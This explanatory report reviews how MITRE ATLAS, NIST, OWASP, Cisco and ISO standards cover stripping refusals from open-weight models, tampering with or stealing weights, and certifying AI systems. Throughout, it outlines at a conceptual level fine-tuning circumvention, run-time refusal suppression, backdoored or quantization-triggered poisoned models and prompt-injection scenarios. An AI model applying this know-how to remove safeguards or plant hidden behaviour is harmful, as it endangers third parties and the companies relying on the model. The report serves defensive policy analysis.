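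When MITRE links alignment to the sub-technique on generative AI, it goes further and recommends training models to resist "attempts to remove safety behavior". This is the closest ATLAS comes to a countermeasure against someone who has the weights. But the training methods it lists are the standard ones, such as learning from human ratings or from examples of good answers, and adversarial fine-tuning quickly undoes their effects. MITRE doesn't list any of the methods researchers have designed specifically to resist tampering, and even those have generally failed in outside tests.

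Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. MITRE added it as a countermeasure in July 2026, with detailed advice on planning an exercise, carrying it out and fixing the weaknesses found. For jailbreaks, MITRE recommends trying long conversations, several languages, encoded requests and requests that include images or other media. These tests all rely on prompts, so a team could follow the advice fully and still not learn what the model would do after an hour of fine-tuning. The advice would therefore not meet the fourth degree of coverage for safeguard removal.

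The sub-technique on generative AI has one further countermeasure, Limit Model Artifact Release, which amounts to keeping production models private. This works if the developer does it before the weights get out, because people can't alter weights they can't get. But a developer who has decided to publish a model has already rejected this advice, and it can't be applied to copies that people have downloaded. It is in effect an argument against open-weight release, and it leaves out the benefits of openness that a developer would want to weigh against the risk.

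Elsewhere in ATLAS, MITRE recognises that defenders can do little about a copy of a model they don't control. It cautions that limiting queries may not help when the attacker works on an offline model, and it describes some techniques for preparing an attack as hard to counter because attackers can carry them out offline. ATLAS lists guardrails and guidelines as mitigations for LLM Jailbreak without a similar caution, although it would apply to them at least as strongly.

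### Attacks on a victim's own model

ATLAS has much more to offer when the attacker changes a model that someone else is using. The main technique is Manipulate AI Model, or T0018, which has four sub-techniques:

- Poison AI Model covers changes to the weights, whether through direct editing, fine-tuning or corrupted training data.
- Modify AI Model Architecture covers adding or removing layers or processing steps.
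- Embed Malware covers hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file.
- Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which MITRE added on July 31, 2026, covers changes to the templates and settings that come packaged with the weights and determine what text the model receives.

The literal wording of Poison AI Model covers safeguard removal, since a person who removes a model's safeguards fine-tunes it or edits its weights to change its behaviour. But the examples and countermeasures suggest a different situation, in which the defender owns the model or the computer it runs on. MITRE links six countermeasures to this sub-technique: access controls, cleaning the training data, keeping records of where the data came from, testing the model, signing the file and red-teaming. Most of these make sense only in that situation.

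These measures make sense for that defender. Access controls restrict who can change the company's model. Code signing lets the company check that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, so the system can refuse to load an altered model that an intruder has swapped in. An intruder who knows everything about the weights may still not have the signing key, so signing can meet the third degree of coverage in case C, where an intruder alters a company's own model.

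Signing is weaker against a dishonest or compromised supplier. A malicious maintainer can sign a harmful model, and so can someone who has taken over a publishing account and obtained the key. The signature shows who released the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model is safe. Unit 42's experiment shows a related problem. The researchers never broke into the original publisher's account, yet a company that trusted the name alone would have had no warning. It could have protected itself by recording the original file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and rejecting any file that didn't match.

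Testing the model can catch some changes that signatures miss. If a supplier delivered a stripped model under the name of the original, a few dozen harmful requests would probably expose it. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase is much harder to find, because testers would have to guess the phrase. MITRE claims only that testing can increase confidence that a model is clean.

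MITRE's red-teaming advice is more thorough for attacks on weights than for jailbreaks. It recommends that a team try to modify or replace the company's weights and adapters, and check whether controlled fine-tuning can introduce a lasting change in behaviour. This is fairly close to a tampering test, but its purpose is to find out whether the company would prevent, notice and reverse an unauthorised change. The exercise doesn't require the team to measure what the model can do after the change, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish a model.

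ATLAS covers the sub-techniques of Manipulate AI Model unevenly. Embed Malware has only one countermeasure of its own, signing. Modify Prompt Construction Logic has none, even though signing the whole file would reveal a changed template as well as changed weights. This looks like an omission in a new sub-technique, though a careful reader could apply countermeasures listed for the parent technique.

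The other technique that mentions weights directly, Full AI Model Access (T0044), covers attackers who have complete knowledge of a model, including its parameters. MITRE describes these attackers using the model offline, where nobody can see them, to develop deceptive inputs and check that an attack works. MITRE treats having the weights as a step towards attacking the system that uses the original model. The technique's two countermeasures are access controls and not distributing the model to users' devices. Both aim to stop attackers from getting the weights, so neither helps once an attacker has them or when the developer publishes them.

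### Changes to activations

No technique in ATLAS specifically covers changing a model's activations while it runs. The nearest is Modify AI Model Architecture, which includes inserting extra operations, or a separate network, into the sequence of calculations. Suppressing the refusal signal at run time adds an operation, so an analyst could reasonably classify it under this technique. But MITRE describes different effects: the model loses the ability to recognise certain categories, wastes computing power, performs badly or acquires a backdoor.

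LLM Jailbreak may be the better choice because it is defined by its result, and suppressing refusal produces that result. However, its list of methods doesn't mention activations. Searching the catalogue for "activation" leads instead to Activation Triggers, a sub-technique about the keywords and events that start an AI agent.

This gap is smaller than the lack of an entry for safeguard removal, because a defender who can't prevent an edit to the weights can't prevent the equivalent change at run time either. The difference between the edit and the run-time change matters mainly to a company checking its own systems, because a checksum detects an edited weights file but not a change to the software that runs it.

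### Checks at model repositories

Repositories such as Hugging Face are unusual in that they can act on a stripped model that belongs to someone else. They can't stop people from modifying a model at home, but they can refuse to host the result, which would make it harder for others to find.

ATLAS addresses repositories in T0115.001 (Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models), which dates from July 31, 2026. MITRE recommends that, before listing a model, repositories scan the file for malware, unsafe code and known vulnerabilities, and test the model for backdoors, data leaks and unexpected behaviour.

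A typical stripped model would pass these checks. Its file contains nothing that attacks the computer, and it has no hidden trigger. It also behaves as expected, since the publisher advertises it as uncensored and the person downloading it wants that. MITRE designed the checks to protect people who download models, but a stripped model endangers the people its user might go on to harm.

A repository could easily check for missing safeguards by sending each modified model a fixed set of harmful requests and comparing the number of refusals with the original's. Deciding what to do about the result would be harder, because some people have legitimate uses for stripped models. The check would also be only a partial measure, since people could move to other sites or exchange files directly, and anyone with the skill could still strip a model themselves. Even so, it would make stripped models less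 convenient to obtain, which none of the countermeasures MITRE links to LLM Jailbreak would do.

### The four cases

The table applies the first four degrees of coverage to the four cases. It leaves out the fifth, enforcement, because MITRE can't penalise anyone. ATLAS doesn't test models, so the last column shows whether it recommends a suitable test.

| Case | Named? | Own entry? | Countermeasure that works? | Suitable test recommended? |
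|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A person privately uses a stripped model | Yes | No | No | No, only prompts |
| B. An employee brings a stripped model into a company | Partly | No | Yes, on machines the company controls | Yes |
| C. An intruder alters a company's model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gaps for dishonest suppliers | Yes |
| D. An intruder steals a closed model's weights | Yes | Yes, shared with other stolen material | Only before the theft | No |

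Case B is the hardest to classify. Unsafe AI Artifacts, a sub-technique that MITRE revised in July 2026, covers files that have a harmful effect when a victim loads them. Such a file doesn't need malicious code, because it can change a model's "safety behavior" using features that the software intentionally supports. The sub-technique fits if the employee downloads a stripped model believing it to be the original. It fits less well if the publisher labelled the model honestly and the employee chose it because it was stripped, since no outsider has deceived anyone and the employee has broken a company rule.

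The countermeasures fit case B better than the definitions do. The company can keep an inventory of the models it uses, compare files against approved versions and train its developers to recognise risky models. MITRE also recommends a red-team exercise in which someone brings an untrusted or modified model in through the normal approval process to see whether anything stops it. These measures can work because the company controls the machines, even though the employee has the weights, but they don't cover a model on the employee's own laptop.

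For case D, the relevant entries are Exfiltration via Cyber Means and AI Intellectual Property Theft. Both have the label "Realized", but this doesn't establish that attackers have stolen the weights of leading closed models, because both entries also cover other material, such as training data. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of such theft.

MITRE recommends access controls, encryption and keeping models off users' devices to prevent theft. It describes the harm mostly as economic, since the thief can use the model without paying its owner. It doesn't mention that the thief could remove the safeguards, which may be the greater danger with a highly capable model. MITRE links red-teaming to copying a model by collecting its answers, but not to stealing the model file.

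### What ATLAS is for

ATLAS has a good defence against much of this criticism. It catalogues what attackers do, and MITRE doesn't present it as proof that anyone is safe. A link between a countermeasure and a technique means that the countermeasure helps with some form of the attack. Guardrails help with prompt jailbreaks, which are the form that most companies running a chatbot face. A company's security team can't do anything about a stranger's private copy of a model, so a catalogue written for that team has little reason to dwell on it. If a buyer hears that a product "covers" ATLAS and assumes this includes stripped models, the vendor is more to blame than MITRE.

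This defence works less well for developers, who are also part of the intended audience. MITRE assigns its countermeasures to stages of development that begin well before release, including data preparation and model training. A developer preparing an open-weight release can still take steps against safeguard removal at those stages, and ATLAS already contains most of the material MITRE would need to explain how.

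One example is Sanitize Training Data, which includes a content policy for keeping unwanted material out of training. MITRE gives explicit or offensive language as an example of such material and links the countermeasure to data poisoning. Removing dangerous technical knowledge from training data is the closest developers have to a defence that still works once someone else has the weights, at least for some subjects. Another example is the red-team exercise for Manipulate AI Model, which already involves changing the weights. MITRE could extend it to test what an open-weight model will do once its refusals are removed, and link both countermeasures to a new sub-technique for safeguard removal.

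MITRE's practical tools have also started with prompts. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) described software for rehearsing attacks on AI systems. It planned to release the software publicly and connect it to Caldera, its platform for simulating attacks on networks. The first scenarios were prompt injections against companies' chatbots, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text the model reads. Testers can choose which model to attack, but these scenarios don't change the model's weights.

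## Do NIST, OWASP and Cisco classify these attacks differently?

Yes, mainly because they use different criteria. NIST, the US standards agency, groups attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, ranks weaknesses in applications. Cisco, the technology company, combines attackers' objectives with types of harmful content. None of the three gives safeguard removal its own entry, though NIST comes closest because it has a name for removing refusals by fine-tuning.

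### NIST: what the attacker wants

NIST's current taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025). It separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, and groups attacks on generative AI by goal: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information, or misusing it. Supply-chain attacks form a fifth group. Most attacks have a numbered entry in an index.

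NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) classifies removing a model's refusals as misuse. Its diagram of attacks on generative AI lists "fine-tuning circumvention" in that category, and its glossary defines the term as fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other built-in safety measures. The attack requires "model control", the ability to change a model's parameters, which an attacker can get through a public fine-tuning service or openly accessible weights. NIST therefore meets the first degree of coverage for case A, in which a person privately uses a model with its refusals removed.

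It doesn't meet the second or third. The index entry for misuse (NISTAML.04) lists only prompt injection. Fine-tuning circumvention has no number, section or countermeasures. The glossary's wording doesn't cover abliteration because it involves no fine-tuning, although it requires the same control over the model.

NIST's definition of misuse probably covers case A, though it is unclear whose restrictions count. NIST defines misuse as getting around technical restrictions set by the "system's owner". Someone who runs a downloaded model arguably owns that system, and nobody can circumvent their own restrictions. But the same passage refers to misuse that "model developers seek to prevent", so Vassilev and colleagues probably meant the developer's restrictions. On that reading, an attacker can have the goal of misuse without breaking into anyone's system.

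The taxonomy contains two measures that could help once someone has the weights, but it lists them under attacks through prompts. One is to remove training data that is mainly useful for developing dangerous abilities. The other is to make society more resilient, for example by having defenders use AI to find software flaws in their own systems. Fixing a flaw protects against hackers whether they prompt a model past its safeguards or use one with the safeguards stripped out. NIST could link both measures to fine-tuning circumvention without any new research.

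NIST's nearest entry for tampering with someone else's model is "Model Poisoning" (NISTAML.051), in which an attacker offers a maliciously designed model for others to build on. Hidden behaviour in such a model can survive the victim's fine-tuning and even further safety training. Vassilev and colleagues suggest scanning model files, examining the model's internals for signs of a backdoor, and designing applications on the assumption that the model can't be trusted.

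They also warn about quantization, a common way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely. An attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once the user quantizes it. A company could therefore test a downloaded model, find nothing wrong, then quantize it and deploy a harmful version.

NIST's nearest entry to weight theft is "Model Extraction" (NISTAML.031), which mostly covers attackers who work out a model's design or parameters by querying it. Limiting queries, one of the suggested defences, does nothing against an intruder who copies the file. NIST's broader category of privacy compromise includes unauthorised access to weights, but no entry specifically covers theft of the file.

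### An attack missing from two catalogues

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, June 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks into eleven types and compares them with NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS. It finds no match in NIST's taxonomy for two types: code injection, which hides malicious code in a model file, and adversarial fine-tuning, which includes fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards.

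They could not place adversarial fine-tuning in ATLAS either, which made it the only attack missing from both catalogues. ATLAS also lacked a place for prompt stealing (reconstructing the prompt behind a generated image), two ways of inferring facts about training data, and Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, software accesses a computer's memory so intensively that nearby bits flip, which can corrupt or leak the weights of a running model.

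This finding isn't quite right for NIST, whose taxonomy names fine-tuning circumvention but doesn't give it a number. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched attacks to numbered entries, so they missed it. If specialists comparing catalogues missed it, a company's security team working through the index probably would too.

The finding about ATLAS is now out of date, since its current jailbreak entry mentions both fine-tuning and direct editing.

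Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method, so they could give adversarial fine-tuning its own entry. They treat "Safeguard Bypass" as an impact that several methods can have, including prompt injection and fine-tuning. ATLAS defines a jailbreak by its result, so it puts both methods in one entry. Despite the separate entry, the countermeasures that Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend don't work in case A, because only a provider can control access to fine-tuning interfaces and monitor the model's behaviour. Yet one of the two studies they cite for adversarial fine-tuning concerned openly available models.

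### OWASP: what can go wrong in an application

The current OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August 2026, lists security risks "facing applications powered by large language models" (OWASP, 2026). A bank's customer-service assistant is one such application. The security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the list treats the model as a component inside the reader's own application. A separate OWASP list covers AI agents.

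This excludes case A. If a fraudster downloads a stripped model and uses it to write phishing emails to a bank's customers, OWASP's readers have no application weakness to fix. The fraudster's software is working as intended, and the bank may not use a language model at all.

The OWASP list is more relevant to case C, in which someone alters a model that a company relies on. In the previous edition, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (now LLM04:2026) warned that attackers could tamper with third-party models, and that openly available models and new fine-tuning methods added to the risk. The trade publication SC Media gives the example of PoisonGPT, an open model that researchers at Mithril Security altered to state false historical facts and then uploaded to Hugging Face. It passed benchmarks and behaved normally in most contexts, so a company could easily have adopted it without noticing the change.

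The other relevant entry is "Data and Model Poisoning" (LLM05:2026), which according to Invicti now includes "fine-tuning subversion". That sounds like safeguard removal, and it would reasonably cover a supplier or intruder who fine-tunes away the refusals of a model in a company's product. Given the list's scope, it probably doesn't cover someone who does this to a private copy. Direct weight editing fits less easily, because OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined data poisoning as manipulating the data used for training, fine-tuning or embedding, and someone can edit weights without touching that data.

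Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the ten risks in the 2026 edition, and weight theft has no category of its own. The omission makes sense for readers who build on another company's model, because they have no secret weights to lose. Developers who do have secret weights can find some relevant material in a separate OWASP guide, where *3. Development-time threats* warns that malicious development tools could gain access to a model's parameters.

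OWASP's ranking method also makes case A hard to see. A vote by practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and data on past incidents for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. These databases mainly record product flaws, so they would normally omit a fraud committed with a private stripped model. Incident counts can mislead even for risks within the list's scope. On incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, a result OWASP attributes to companies' efforts to defend against it.

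OWASP's general advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. This is good advice for a company that might be running a stripped or altered model, because a model that can't make payments or read customer records can do less damage. In case A, however, the person misusing the model also builds the surrounding system.

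An appendix maps the 2026 edition's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Each mapping starts from a weakness in an application, so the mappings don't widen the edition's coverage. The appendix also includes two NIST documents, but not the taxonomy that names fine-tuning circumvention.

### Cisco: objectives and harms

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also lists 25 types of harmful content, because attackers often use technical attacks to obtain it.

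"Jailbreak" (OB-002) is the objective in Cisco's framework closest to safeguard removal. Its five subtechniques include manipulating the context, disguising a request and getting several agents to cooperate. None of them involves changing the weights, so the framework is narrower on this point than the current version of ATLAS.

Tampering comes under "Supply Chain Compromise" (OB-009), which includes a subtechnique called "Backdoors and Trojans". A separate list of supply-chain threats includes poisoned weights and malicious adapters under "Model Manipulation and Tampering". Chang and colleagues describe this group as changes that create "bias, trojans, or stealthy triggers". A model whose publisher openly advertises that it never refuses may have none of these.

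Cisco classifies model theft under "Model Theft / Extraction" (OB-010). Its subtechniques include stealing a model through API queries and reconstructing its weights, but none covers copying the weights file.

The framework partly covers Case A through its harmful results. Its content types include malware, scams, terrorism and weapons, and Chang and colleagues say that such content can arise without an attack. An analyst could classify the fraudster's phishing emails under one of these types or under the objective "System Misuse / Malicious Application" (OB-018). Neither label would show that someone had removed the model's safeguards. An analyst needs to know this to choose a response, because Cisco's main measures against harmful content are output filters and usage policies, which a private user can ignore.

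Chang and colleagues say that organisations can map each of the framework's objectives to specific controls, but that the first release "does not comprehensively capture these". Some labels are also inconsistent. For instance, OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in the main text and "Persistence" in the appendix, so a company that cites only the number could mean either. Cisco maintains a newer version online, where it can correct such errors.

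### Cisco's criticism of ATLAS

Chang and colleagues argue that ATLAS has gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that use several media, and systems of cooperating agents. They also say it relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices. In a comparison on seven dimensions, they give Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "Yes" only for AI security.

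The criticism about harmful content is fair, and it applies to stripped models, because ATLAS covers harm to outsiders only when the attacker abuses a victim's system. The point about agents is out of date, since many of the entries MITRE has added are about them. The complaint about controls seems overstated, because ATLAS already listed countermeasures when Cisco published its framework, and the controls in Cisco's framework were themselves incomplete.

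Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers adopt its categories and see the free alternatives as incomplete. It also chose the comparison's seven dimensions and graded its own framework on them. Its criticisms may still be right, and Cisco has also contributed to public work, since two of the six people who wrote NIST's taxonomy were Cisco employees. But none of the dimensions concerns what someone can do with a model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show that Cisco's framework, like ATLAS, has no entry for safeguard removal.

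### The four cases

The table shows whether each scheme names the attack, gives it an entry, and offers a countermeasure that works. "Partly" in the last category means the countermeasure limits the damage or catches only some forms of the attack.

| Case | NIST | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A person privately uses a stripped model | Named: yes, for fine-tuning. Entry: no. Countermeasure: no | Outside the list's scope | Named: only the resulting harm. Entry: no. Countermeasure: no |
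| B. An employee brings a stripped model into a company | Named: partly. Entry: no. Countermeasure: partly | Named: partly. Entry: no. Countermeasure: partly |
| C. An intruder alters a company's model | Named: yes. Entry: yes. Countermeasure: partly | Named: yes. Entry: yes, across two categories. Countermeasure: partly | Named: yes. Entry: yes. Countermeasure: partly |
| D. An intruder steals a closed model's weights | Named: yes. Entry: only for extraction. Countermeasure: only against queries | No category of its own | Named: yes. Entry: yes, shared with extraction. Countermeasure: not fully mapped |

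All three schemes have the same difficulty with case B as ATLAS does. Their supply-chain entries fit an employee who was deceived by a supplier better than one who wanted a stripped model. The company can still limit what the model can access, regardless of why the employee chose it.

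## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say about a model's weights?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives very little information about a model's weights. It shows that an independent auditor examined how an organisation manages its AI risks and was satisfied. It doesn't show that anyone tested a particular model, checked that its weights were unaltered or measured how easily its refusals can be removed. The organisation decides which of its AI systems the certificate covers and which risks it will accept, so two certified companies may have treated the same model very differently.

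### How the standard works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish voluntary standards. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001, is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products. It is a management-system standard, like ISO's standard for quality. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than to examine specific applications closely.

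An organisation that wants a certificate goes through these steps:

1. It sets the scope, which means deciding which of its activities and AI systems the rules will apply to, and writes this down. If the scope covers one department, "the organisation" means only that department in every later requirement.
2. It assesses the risks. It first sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, then estimates how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for itself, for individuals and for society.
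3. It assesses the impact of each AI system on people outside the organisation, including the impact of "foreseeable misuse".
4. It chooses controls, meaning any measures that change a risk. It compares its choices with a reference list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one, and adds others if the list isn't enough.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and leaving out others. One permitted reason for leaving out a control is that the organisation's own risk assessment found it unnecessary.
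6. Its management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

After that, the organisation runs the management system, audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. An outside certification body then audits the organisation to check whether the system meets the standard and is followed in practice.

Much depends on the organisation's judgement in the first two steps, because the later steps build on them. A company that never identifies safeguard removal as a risk has no reason to choose a control against it. Even a well-chosen control may not work. ISO notes in its definition of "control" that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, though it requires organisations to plan how they will evaluate their actions.

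### Which controls bear on the weights?

NIST's mapping between its AI risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 gives the titles of the standard's controls. Several are relevant to weights. The last column below shows how a company could apply them, but none of the titles specifies these steps.

| Subject | Relevant controls | What a company could do about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Documentation of data, tools and computing resources | Keep an inventory of its models and their versions |
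| Life cycle | Verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, event logs | Test refusals after fine-tuning and watch for changes in behaviour |
| Suppliers | Allocating responsibilities, suppliers | Check who published a downloaded model and whether the file is the original |
| Use | Processes for responsible use, intended use | Forbid models that nobody has approved |
| Impact | Effects on individuals and society | Consider what outsiders could suffer if someone stripped the model |

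No control title mentions weights, tampering, theft or safeguard removal, though Annex B's guidance on applying the controls has more detail than the titles. For instance, OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that the guidance on development data briefly mentions security risks during development. But the guidance is weaker than the controls. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a lecture for students, explains that the controls use "shall" while the guidance mostly uses "should". It adds that the life-cycle controls set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined. A company that applies the verification control must therefore have some way of verifying its AI system, but it largely decides what to verify.

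NIST's mapping also suggests that the controls cover security thinly. One outcome in NIST's framework is that an organisation evaluates and documents its AI system's security and resilience. The mapping matches this outcome to seven controls, including those on roles and responsibilities, alignment with other policies, and documentation of the system's design. None of the seven has "security" in its title, and the control on verification isn't among them. The framework's safety outcome fits the controls better, since the mapping matches it to those on verification, monitoring and event logs.

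*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a review of the security of models sold as cloud services, came to a similar judgement. It checked seven groups of standards and laws against six goals, including keeping the model confidential, making it follow its behaviour policies, and being able to account for its output. It counted a framework as covering a goal only if the framework listed concrete threats or requirements. For every goal except accountability, it found that the Annex A controls addressed the goal "only at the level of the management system".

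This rating supports the view that Annex A lacks instructions for stopping theft or keeping a model's refusals working. But the rating is brief, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain it control by control. They also excluded open-weight safety research that involves directly modifying the weights, so their review is better evidence about hosted models than about a model running on someone's own computer with its refusals removed.

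The review also found that none of the frameworks requires providers to let customers verify which model answered their requests. Researchers have found services whose models differed from the ones advertised. A buyer could see good safety test results for one model, pay for access to it and receive answers from another, and a certificate wouldn't show that the model had been swapped.

### What the auditors must know, and what they see

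A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certification bodies (ISO, 2025). Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training and at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus at least one year of work involving AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and some experience of auditing other management systems. The audit team as a group must know every control in Annex A, how to implement them, and the technologies involved, such as machine learning.

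These requirements should rule out auditors who know nothing about AI, but an auditor who meets them may still not know that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Experienced auditors are also scarce because the standard is new. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor can count three audits of information-security systems in place of three audits of AI systems.

Independence rules limit what auditors may tell their clients. A certification body can't advise its clients on managing AI, information security or risk, and it can't carry out their internal audits. An auditor who notices a weakness may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. This keeps auditors from checking their own advice, but it also means a company can't rely on its auditor to tell it which tampering tests to run.

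Auditors may not see all of a company's information. Before the audit, the company tells the certification body what it considers too sensitive to share. This may include source code, raw data and records of how well its controls work. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. For example, a company could ask to withhold its safety-test results, but the certification body would have to judge whether it needed them.

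An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services, so a vendor that puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a model is making a claim that the certificate expressly doesn't support. ISO allows a separate product-certification scheme to use the certificate, but that scheme would need its own requirements for the product.

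A buyer can ask for the statement of applicability, since ISO requires companies to make their necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The statement would show whether the company applies the verification control. It probably wouldn't show what the company tested, so the buyer would also need the test results and evidence that they came from the weights now in use.

### One model, four audits

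Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old claims letters so that it can answer customers' questions. The original model refused 95 of 100 harmful test requests. The fine-tuned model would refuse only 60, but the insurer has not repeated the test. The insurer did not mean to weaken the safeguards, so this is the accidental kind of tampering.

The auditor asks for the scope, the risk register, the impact assessment, the statement of applicability and the plan that management signed. The evidence also includes a record of the model's origin, a test report showing that it answers 93 percent of claims questions correctly, event logs, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews. All of these documents may be complete and accurate without including the drop from 95 to 60.

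The result then depends on what the insurer wrote down:

| The insurer's records | What the auditor finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The scope covers only a fraud-detection system | Nothing about the assistant | Pass |
| The assistant is in scope, but the risk register doesn't mention refusals | Good records of the risks the insurer thought of | Pass, unless the auditor asks about misuse |
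| The assistant is in scope, and management has accepted the risk of weaker refusals | A signed decision, with reasons, not to repeat the test | Pass, if the reasons are sound |
| The assistant is in scope, and the insurer's own procedure requires a safety test after fine-tuning | No test results | Nonconformity |

With the narrow scope, the certificate is accurate but irrelevant to anyone who uses the assistant. A customer who sees only the insurer's name and the standard's number could easily miss this. ISO requires companies to consider their circumstances and interested parties when they set the scope, so an auditor could question an obviously convenient one. But covering only part of a business is normal, and sometimes sensible for a company that is just starting.

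When the risk register leaves out refusals, the auditor's best ground for objecting is foreseeable misuse. An insurer can easily foresee that some customers will ask its assistant for help with a fraudulent claim. If the impact assessment never considered misuse, it doesn't meet the standard. The insurer is in a stronger position if it considered fraud and concluded from the original developer's tests that the model would refuse. The auditor can recognize the mistake only if they know that those tests may no longer apply to the fine-tuned model.

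Accepting the risk can be reasonable. The assistant might be available only to logged-in customers, with a filter outside the model that blocks anything unrelated to claims. Customers can't switch the filter off because the insurer hosts the model. The signed decision also records who accepted the risk and why, which would be useful if something went wrong.

Only the insurer that required a test and skipped it clearly fails to meet the standard, even though its model is no worse than the others. It has to correct the nonconformity and remove its cause, so running the missing test once isn't enough. Whether it is refused the certificate or loses it depends on how serious the auditors consider the lapse. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of refusals, so even after running the test, management could accept the result of 60 under its own criteria.

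A demanding internal procedure gives a company more ways to fail an audit than a vague one, so a cautious compliance department may prefer to promise less. Auditors can object if the vague procedure falls short of the standard, but the standard doesn't explicitly require a refusal test.

### Is it fair to expect more of a process standard?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it is meant to make a company look for risks in its own systems, not to list attacks. A company that does this honestly should find the problem with its fine-tuned model. The required assessments should help, since the risk assessment must consider harm to individuals and society, and the impact assessment must consider misuse. ISO also tells companies that Annex A isn't exhaustive.

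A general duty to assess misuse has a practical advantage over a list of attacks because it covers new attacks as soon as they exist. ISO published the standard in December 2023, and Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in 2024. A list fixed in 2023 would have missed abliteration, and might still omit it today, because the European version that SIST's *Information technology* (2026) lists was adopted from the same 2023 text. The standard also has to work for a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a shop that uses it to predict sales, and neither needs a detailed rule about refusals.

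This reply is persuasive about the standard's design, but less so about a certificate's value as evidence. The process finds a risk only if someone involved knows to look for it, so a company without good AI security staff may follow every step and still miss the problem. A company that has such staff would probably test its fine-tuned model even without a standard. The standard probably helps most at companies where someone has noticed the risk but needs a formal way to get management to deal with it.

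ISO could narrow the gap without listing specific attacks in the standard. For example, it could require companies to repeat their relevant safety tests whenever they change a model's weights, and to record which version they tested. This requirement would cover fine-tuning, abliteration and any methods invented later. Companies would have to know the test results but could still decide which results were acceptable.

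### What ISO's security standards add

ISO/IEC 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, and many companies hold both certificates. It concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so it is much better suited to weight theft and unauthorised changes. The company still has to identify what needs protecting. OWASP notes that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't explicitly cover AI development environments, but its process can protect them if the company adds model parameters and training data to its list of assets.

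Once the weights are on that list, familiar measures apply, such as encryption, restricted access and monitoring for suspicious changes. OWASP also recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before each deployment or update. Companies usually keep their sensitive data in the live system and give developers harmless test data, but AI developers often need the real data and the weights. The usual separation of development from the live system is therefore not enough, and the development side needs restricted areas too.

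On October 14, 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard specifically on security threats to AI systems. It explains the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard, it covers at least a dozen threats, including model poisoning and model stealing, with about a page of advice on each. OWASP contributed 70 pages of material to the standard.

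ISO/IEC 27090 could supply some of the knowledge that companies and auditors need to use ISO/IEC 42001 well. A risk assessor who might not have thought of altered weights can now find the threat there. But ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it doesn't oblige a certified company to do anything. According to ISO27001security, it covers attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, not the misuse of AI against third parties, and largely leaves out threats from insiders. It should therefore help most against intruders who alter or steal a model, and least against people who remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

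### The four cases

No control title in ISO/IEC 42001 names any of the four cases, so none of them has its own entry. The table shows the other three degrees of coverage. "Enforced" here means a certification body can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate, which affects only the certified company.

| Case | Countermeasure that works? | Tested for? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A person privately uses a stripped model | None specified | Only if the developer chooses to | Not against the user |
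| B. An employee brings a stripped model into a company | Possible on machines the company controls | Only if the company chooses to | If the company breaks the standard or its own rules |
| C. An intruder alters a company's model | Possible, especially with ISO/IEC 27001 | Only if the company chooses to | If the company breaks the standard or its own rules |
| D. An intruder steals a closed model's weights | Possible before the theft, especially with ISO/IEC 27001 | Only if the company chooses to | If the company breaks the standard or its own rules |

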